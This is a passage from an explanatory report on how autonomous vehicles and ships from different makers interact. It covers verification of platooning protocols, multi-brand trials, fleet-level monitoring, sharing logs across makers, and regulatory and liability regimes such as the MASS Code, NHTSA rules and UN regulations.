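No single tool could do all of this. One model checker took around 12 hours to check the actual decision-making code of a single vehicle. It could not handle a whole platoon, so the researchers built a simplified model of a leader and three vehicles by hand, and a second tool checked its timing in under three seconds. In this model, the leader never agrees to a request before the gap is open, and joining takes 50 to 90 seconds. The paper's durations for the separate steps add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model must include extra waiting that the paper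 does not explain. Because the model was built by hand, these results would be more convincing if someone else checked it.

The proofs also assume that vehicles always adjust their gaps in time and that the leader handles one request at a time, although the model allows a vehicle to fail to change lanes in time. The researchers did not verify the steering and speed controllers. The properties concern what a program has recorded, so a vehicle that wrongly calculates that it is in the correct lane could switch on automatic speed control without violating any of them.

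The most serious omission is late messages. The researchers had planned procedures for keeping a platoon safe during short delays and dissolving it during long ones. When they added these procedures, the tool for verifying the vehicle's code could no longer verify anything. The number of combined states grows very quickly with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle had 20 possible states, four vehicles would have 160,000 combinations and ten would have about 10 trillion.

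Kamali and colleagues divided the verification in a way that would suit several makers. They proved that if each vehicle's code has the required properties in a sufficiently general environment, and the simplified model has the required timing, then the whole system has both. Each maker could therefore check its own code privately and publish only a simplified model of how its vehicle responds to messages. The other makers would have to trust that the published model matches the code.

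### Physical tests across makers

Most public tests of independently built vehicles driving together have taken place in research projects. At the first Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, held in Helmond in the Netherlands in May 2011, nine teams formed and maintained platoons. *The Experience of DRIVERTIVE-DRIVERless cooperaTIve VEhicle-Team in the 2016 GCDC* (Parra Alonso, Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues, 2017) describes how the winning car calculated a suitable acceleration with respect to each vehicle in the platoon separately and used the lowest. This is a cautious way to drive with unfamiliar vehicles, but a single vehicle that drives badly can slow down every car that uses this method.

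In the second challenge, in May 2016, ten teams had to merge two platoons and cross a T-junction. For the merge, a roadside unit sent a start signal, the cars identified their new neighbours by radio, and a token passed from car to car so that only one merged at a time. At the junction, where the speed limit was 30 km/h, two competitors had to cross as quickly as possible while giving way to the organisers' car and keeping 7.5 metres from other vehicles.

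The organisers supplied the protocol for each scenario, and the teams built everything else as they wished. *Cooperative automated driving for various traffic scenarios* (Dolk, den Ouden and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the main difficulties was making independently developed vehicles work together. Parra Alonso and colleagues nevertheless concluded that very different vehicles with different implementations of the protocol can cooperate.

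The challenge shows that such cooperation is possible, but not how reliable it is. The judges averaged each team's best runs, which suits a competition but leaves the worst runs out of the score. According to Applus IDIADA's *The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (2016), the winner was meant to be the most cooperative car, not the most robust. Cars on public roads also need to cope with other vehicles that do not cooperate.

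The ENSEMBLE project ran from 2018 to 2022 and involved commercial truck makers. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* (2022) reports that seven European brands agreed on a common protocol and each built its own version. ERTICO's *ENSEMBLE organises a multi brand truck platooning live demo* describes tests with one brand, then three, then all seven. The small groups held nine test sessions, each with two to four trucks. In September 2021, the seven trucks drove together near Barcelona, on a test track and on public roads.

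If it matters which brand follows which, seven brands give 7 × 6 = 42 pairings of a follower and the truck ahead, not counting trucks of the same brand. A platoon of seven trucks contains six of these pairings, so testing them all takes at least seven line-ups.

The project's impact studies also found that when a platoon of seven trucks passed a motorway entry, slower cars merged into the gaps between the trucks. The trucks widen the gap when they detect such a car, but the project still advised against long platoons or short gaps near entries.

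All seven trucks had drivers and kept a headway of at least 1.5 seconds, so their software provided driver support. ENSEMBLE also specified a version with driverless following trucks but never built it, because the partners did not consider the technology safe enough.

In the United States, ITS Digest's *Connected Vehicle Pilots Demonstrate Interoperability* reports 102 test runs with six vehicles that carried radio units from five suppliers. The tests covered collision warnings, brake warnings and traffic signal messages. They showed that equipment from different suppliers can exchange these messages, but not that automated cars respond to them in compatible ways. Even if every run had succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule at 95% confidence.

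The road tests of manoeuvre messages in 2025 and 2026 also mainly checked whether the messages work. Robotaxis from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox already meet on ordinary streets in Austin. These encounters are realistic, but nobody controls their starting conditions or can easily repeat them with new software, and each company records only its own side.

### Monitoring vehicles in service

Since testing cannot cover every combination, some failures will first appear in traffic. A maker that counts only collisions will notice them late. Measuring how the whole group behaves can give an earlier warning because it reveals mild problems that occur often.

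One such measure is the number of vehicles stopped for an unusually long time at once. Suppose a city fleet normally averages two such cars. If the stops are independent, about one check in 21,500 will find ten or more. With a check every five minutes, an alarm set at ten would go off by chance about once in 75 days.

Pooling counts across fleets can reveal problems that each fleet would miss alone. If three such fleets each have seven cars standing still, none reaches its alarm level. Together they have 21 when six would be normal, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about one check in 700,000. The likely explanation is a common cause, such as a power cut or a failed mobile network.

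Repeated yielding is a useful measure when testing vehicles or vessels from two makers together. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) describes simulations of three Japanese road junctions with 20 vehicles at a time, six of them connected and automated. Vehicles often yielded to each other repeatedly near the point where their paths met, which increased travel times.

Suppose two cars repeatedly yield to each other in 3 of 10,000 encounters between maker A's cars, 4 of 10,000 between maker B's, and 40 of 10,000 between an A and a B. The two programs are then probably incompatible, even though each works well with its own copies. This is the same comparison as a cross-play test, but made in real traffic. It needs thousands of encounters instead of millions because the failure is common. A low count does not rule out collisions, though, because it leaves out encounters in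 which both cars go.

An operator can measure how disturbances grow by comparing speed drops along a line of cars. If the first car slows by 3 metres per second and the fifth car behind it slows by 5, the drop has grown by an average factor of (5/3)^(1/5) per car, or about 11%. No single maker can measure this well, because its cars are scattered among others. An operator with a roadside system that tracks every vehicle, like the one on Interstate 24 near Nashville, can do so, and can also check whether growth increases after one maker's update.

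At sea, recorded AIS data could reveal pairs of ships that turn away from each other and then both turn back. Monitoring can also take place on board. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes how Krasowski and colleagues monitored compliance with a navigation rule, written in Signal Temporal Logic, during simulated voyages. Their monitor predicts the margin by which the ship will comply, allowing for errors in the ship model.

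### What investigators need from each side

A group measure can reveal that two makers' cars often get stuck, but finding the reason takes records from both. From each vehicle, investigators need:

- the messages it sent and received, and any agreement it treated as binding;
- the objects its software detected, and the path it predicted for each;
- its own planned path and its actual movements;
- instructions from remote workers or the company's servers;
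- the versions of its software and maps.

In the Austin standoff, the Waymo's record of detected objects would show which end of the Zoox its software identified as the front, and the Zoox's planned path would show whether it was still trying to pass. In the merge where two makers interpreted an acceptance differently, only the records of the agreement would show the cause.

The logs also need a common time. If the clocks differ by half a second, a cancellation sent 0.3 seconds before a car started moving can appear to have come afterwards. Satellite positioning usually provides accurate time, but investigators can check it if the cars exchanged messages. Suppose car A sent a message at 10.00 seconds on its own clock, and B recorded its arrival at 10.51. B replied at 10.61, and A received the reply at 10.12. If both messages took equally long, B's clock was ahead by

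[(10.51 − 10.00) + (10.61 − 10.12)] / 2 = 0.50 seconds,

and each message took 0.01 seconds. For cars without radios, investigators would need an event that both recorded, such as a traffic signal changing.

A vehicle cannot keep detailed records of every trip forever. If one car's software detects a standoff and saves the data, the other car may overwrite its own data because its software detected nothing unusual. The first car could ask the other to save the last minute of data, or its maker could ask the other company within an agreed period. With both records, engineers can recreate the encounter in a simulator, run both makers' software in it, and keep it as a test for future versions.

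### Trade secrets

Makers can reasonably object that sharing their software and logs would help competitors. A record of how a car predicts what other road users will do reveals part of what its maker has spent years developing.

Makers can test their vehicles together without sharing their software, as in ENSEMBLE, where each truck brand used its own implementation of the common protocol. In simulation, a maker can supply a compiled program that exposes only its inputs and outputs. Sitorus and colleagues use such black-box models, packaged under a common standard, the Functional Mock-up Interface, and note that the models protect intellectual property. Testers can replace one maker's model with another's without rebuilding the rest of the simulation.

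A competitor that could run a maker's compiled software without limit could still record its responses to thousands of situations and train a copy. Gunter and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they fitted models to commercial cruise controllers. A neutral organisation should therefore run the tests and return only the failures and the data needed to understand them.

Some of the groundwork for this exists in shipping. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* presents a prototype test system, developed with manufacturers, that automatically checks compliance with the collision regulations. *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes work by DNV, the Norwegian classification society, on an automatic tool for large-scale simulation tests. Classification societies already review confidential ship designs, so makers may trust them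 more readily than they would a competitor.

The neutral organisation also has to know that it is testing the same software that the vehicles run. The maker could supply a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Each vehicle would log the fingerprint of its own software, and investigators could compare the two. If the simulator needs a modified version, the fingerprints will differ, and someone would have to review the changes.

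The objection to sharing logs is weaker for some data than for others. The other car has already received the messages and observed the movements, so sharing them reveals little. Predictions and detected objects are more sensitive, so makers could give them only to an independent investigator, and only for the half-minute or so before a failure. Investigators would then miss a cause that arose earlier, such as a wrong map or a remote worker's instruction, so they need a way to request more data.

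## What regulators require

Rival makers have little reason to share logs or test their software together unless a regulator requires it. Regulators issued many new rules for automated vehicles and ships in 2026, but nearly all concern one system at a time. None of the main regimes clearly requires two makers to analyse how their systems behave when they meet. Some rules address groups of systems, such as ships that share a control centre on shore or one company's robotaxis.

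### Rules for radios, messages and behaviour

A rule can require a vehicle to carry a radio, fix the format of its messages, or govern what it does. Large ships are subject to all three kinds of rule. They must carry AIS, which has a fixed message format, and the COLREGs determine which ship gives way. In May 2026, the IMO introduced VDES as an alternative to AIS, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026). VDES changes what ships can send each other, but the rules on how they must respond stay the same.

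In January 2017, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring V2V radios in all new cars and light trucks. The proposal also specified what the status messages must contain, but it let manufacturers decide whether a car that received one would warn its driver or brake. By the time NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023, the Federal Communications Commission had given more than half of the radio band to other uses. India has since drafted a rule that would require V2V equipment from October 2028.

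The best argument for making radios compulsory is that few people would choose to pay for one, because early buyers get little benefit. Suppose that only new cars have radios and that new cars replace 6% of all cars each year. After five years, 30% of cars have a radio, but both cars have one in only 9% of encounters. After ten years, the figures are 60% and 36%. A radio alone does not determine which car goes first, so a rule that only requires radios leaves that decision to the manufacturers.

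### The MASS Code

IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships and has been available for voluntary use since 1 July. One of its aims is for all ships to coexist "without impeding or negatively impacting each other".

The chapter on risk assessment is narrower. It covers risks to people on board, the environment and the autonomous ship itself, but does not list other ships. It refers to STPA as a possible method and includes "systemic" hazards, which can arise from unforeseen interactions between parts of a system. An analyst could therefore treat several ships as one system, but the chapter does not require this.

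The navigation chapter comes closer. An autonomous ship must follow the COLREGs, and in avoiding one collision it should not create another situation with intolerable risk to itself or other ships. In the earlier three-ship example, the northbound ship slowed down, which was safe only if the eastbound ship kept its course. To meet the provision on avoiding collisions, the northbound ship's maker would have to consider how other ships might respond. The Code does not explain how to do this when another maker's program controls one of those ships, and it gives no figures for the COLREGs' vague terms.

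The connectivity chapter covers the link between a ship and its control centre on shore. The link must keep its capacity after any single failure. If it becomes too poor, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, which is a planned safe condition. Communication with other ships appears only in an annex, in a list of limits that an owner may describe when applying for approval. The list also suggests a limit on traffic density, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. This could keep a ship out of untested encounters, although the count would not depend on what software the ships run. A separate one-sentence provision calls for interoperability but does not set a message format.

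The Code covers ships that share a control centre in more detail. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one autonomous ship must trigger an alarm, and a failure at the centre must not leave its ships in an unsafe state. These provisions address the kind of problem Waymo had in San Francisco, where many cars needed help from the same staff. They don't cover ships from different companies that all slow down in a strait because the same satellite has failed.

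The rules on records require a ship to keep its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions, and to give the data to the authorities on request. After a near miss between two autonomous ships, investigators could therefore compare the data from both, if it is requested before it is deleted.

MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version of the Code. In December 2026 the IMO's safety committee was due to re-establish a working group to plan a trial period for gathering experience with the voluntary Code. The IMO plans to draft the mandatory Code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. This leaves time to add provisions on encounters between autonomous ships if owners report such encounters during the trial period.

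### American vehicle standards

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes several proposals to adapt older standards to cars without manual controls. For example, a car with no steering wheel or pedals would not need windscreen wipers or a display of the selected gear. These changes would remove obstacles to new designs, but they do not address how the cars interact with each other.

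In March 2026, NHTSA also began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. By law, such a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with tests that a maker can use to check its own vehicle, which favours testing one car at a time. A requirement to cooperate well with all other makers' cars would be hard to test, because the result would change whenever another maker updated its software. NHTSA could instead test each car against a fixed set of simulated partners, including some that hesitate or break an agreement.

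An NHTSA order already requires companies to report certain crashes. Between June and the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. Its follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The order does not cover a standoff or blocked street without a crash. NHTSA has also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. If this means that only one company reports a collision between two companies' cars, investigators will start with evidence from only that company.

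### Blocked emergency vehicles

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions. It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and threatened to use its enforcement powers, but the letter did not create a new legal requirement.

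Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets the letter as aimed at Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 American cities. All the failures NHTSA lists can occur with a single car, and better detection of flashing lights would help with most of them. Better detection would not have shortened the queue for remote help during the San Francisco blackout, or the time city dispatchers spent on hold.

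Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, emergency officials can send an autonomous vehicle company an electronic message that marks an area to avoid. From July 2026, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. This spares officials from dealing with each car separately. However, if hundreds of cars leave at once by the same streets, they could block fire engines coming in. A company should therefore test its response with the whole fleet in a simulator, and may need to have some cars park instead of leaving.

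### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. Countries that apply such a regulation accept each other's vehicle approvals. Such regulations normally enter into force about six months after countries receive notice, unless more than a fifth object, so this one could apply from early 2027.

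The other is a global technical regulation, intended for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. Governments that vote for one are expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of it. If they decide they cannot, they give the reason in writing, as NHTSA (2026) explained before the vote. The United States voted in favour, but the regulation does not yet bind American car makers.

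According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a maker to have a safety management system, to test its driving system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, to produce a safety case for that system, and to have a way to monitor its vehicles after sale. Each duty falls on one maker and concerns its own system. A good safety case would include encounters with other automated cars, because those cars are part of the traffic. But a maker can usually only guess how a rival's software will respond, and the listed duties do not include joint tests or a shared contract.

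### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, vehicles are also approved one type at a time. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for making sure it continues to do so.

However, the Act also requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim concerns the combined effect of all the vehicles. Cars that each drove well could meet the first aim but fail the second if together they caused jams and crashes behind them. The government must also monitor the vehicles' general performance and report on it every year.

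A national average is too coarse to reveal most group failures. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year, so an evening on which stalled cars delayed several ambulances would hardly affect the total. The Act's inspectors could be more useful, because they can investigate incidents to find causes and reduce future risk without having to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

The Act leaves most of the detail to secondary rules. In 2025 the government announced that the full system would start in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services possible under permits from spring 2026. Before granting a permit, the authorities must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the permit is likely to affect substantially. During this consultation, a city could ask how the operator would handle a blackout.

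### Who pays when both systems comply

Suppose two cars from different makers collide while merging because they interpreted an acceptance differently, as in the hazard analysis above, and injure someone in a third car. Both cars met every safety rule, and neither malfunctioned.

In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays for an accident that the vehicle caused, or partly caused, while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove which program was at fault. The insurers can then try to recover the money from each other or from the makers, for which they need both cars' logs.

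The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products that connect to it. This seems to cover two cars that negotiate a merge by radio, but it may not cover two robotaxis that only observe each other. If both cars are defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either maker.

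In the United States, the law depends more on the state. Complying with a federal vehicle standard does not protect a maker from a lawsuit, but the victim generally has to prove negligence or a defect. In this case, each maker could argue that its own interpretation was reasonable and the other's was not. Some states also require each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault, so a victim who can prove only one maker's fault may not recover full damages.

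At sea, the 1910 Collision Convention divides the damage in proportion to each ship's fault, or equally if the proportions cannot be established. If the cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own losses. This could happen when two ships collide even though both their programs followed a defensible reading of the COLREGs. A court might still find fault, because the COLREGs do not excuse a ship that neglects ordinary precautions. The MASS Code keeps a human master responsible for every autonomous ship, but it is unclear how far a master on shore would be at fault for a design choice in the software.

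All these laws work better for collisions than for delays. During the San Francisco blackout, a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance without hitting it. A patient harmed by such a delay would have to prove that an earlier arrival would have helped and that the company had a duty to prevent the delay. If forty cars from three companies blocked the street, the patient would also have to show which of them caused the delay. Regulators therefore have more reason to set rules in advance for blocked streets than for collisions, which makers already have an incentive to prevent because they may have to pay damages.

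### Whether to fix a common standard for behaviour

A common rule for who goes first is valuable even if it is not the best possible rule, as the tie-break in TCAS shows. If regulators don't set one for the road, the largest fleet's behaviour may become the standard without public review. A standard that defined what an acceptance means would also make liability clearer, because the crash in the merge would have an identifiable cause and at least one maker would have broken a rule.

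The history of V2V in the United States shows the risk of choosing a technology too early. The 2017 proposal was built around a Wi-Fi-based radio, but the communications regulator later turned to a cellular one. If the requirement had taken effect, millions of cars might now carry obsolete radios. Similarly, NHTSA used to exempt automated vehicles under conditions that applied for a vehicle's whole life, but found this often impractical because the technology changes so quickly. It now plans to update the conditions as a company's system develops or safety problems appear. The motoring federation's advocacy director, quoted in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, likewise describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

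A common rule can also spread a mistake to every new car, just as a widely used cruise controller would. These objections are strong against a standard for driving style, but much weaker against a short list of conventions. Regulators could define what an acceptance commits a car to, when it expires, which car yields in a tie and what both cars do if messages stop. These conventions don't depend on the type of radio or a maker's software design. Regulators could leave following distances, route choice and negotiation methods unstandardised for longer, within safety limits.

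For whole fleets, regulators could set a required result and let companies decide how to achieve it. For example, a permit could require an operator to get every car in a city moving or safely parked within ten minutes of a power cut. A company with 1,000 cars that each need a minute of help could hire 100 remote workers or design its cars to need less help. Either way, the regulator would need evidence from a drill or simulation with the whole fleet.

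Even a short list of conventions will need corrections, as TCAS did after Überlingen. Each car could include in its messages the version of the rules it follows, and two cars with different versions could use the older one if both still support it. Cars that only observe each other cannot compare versions, so every maker would have to adopt a change to their right-of-way rules on the same date.
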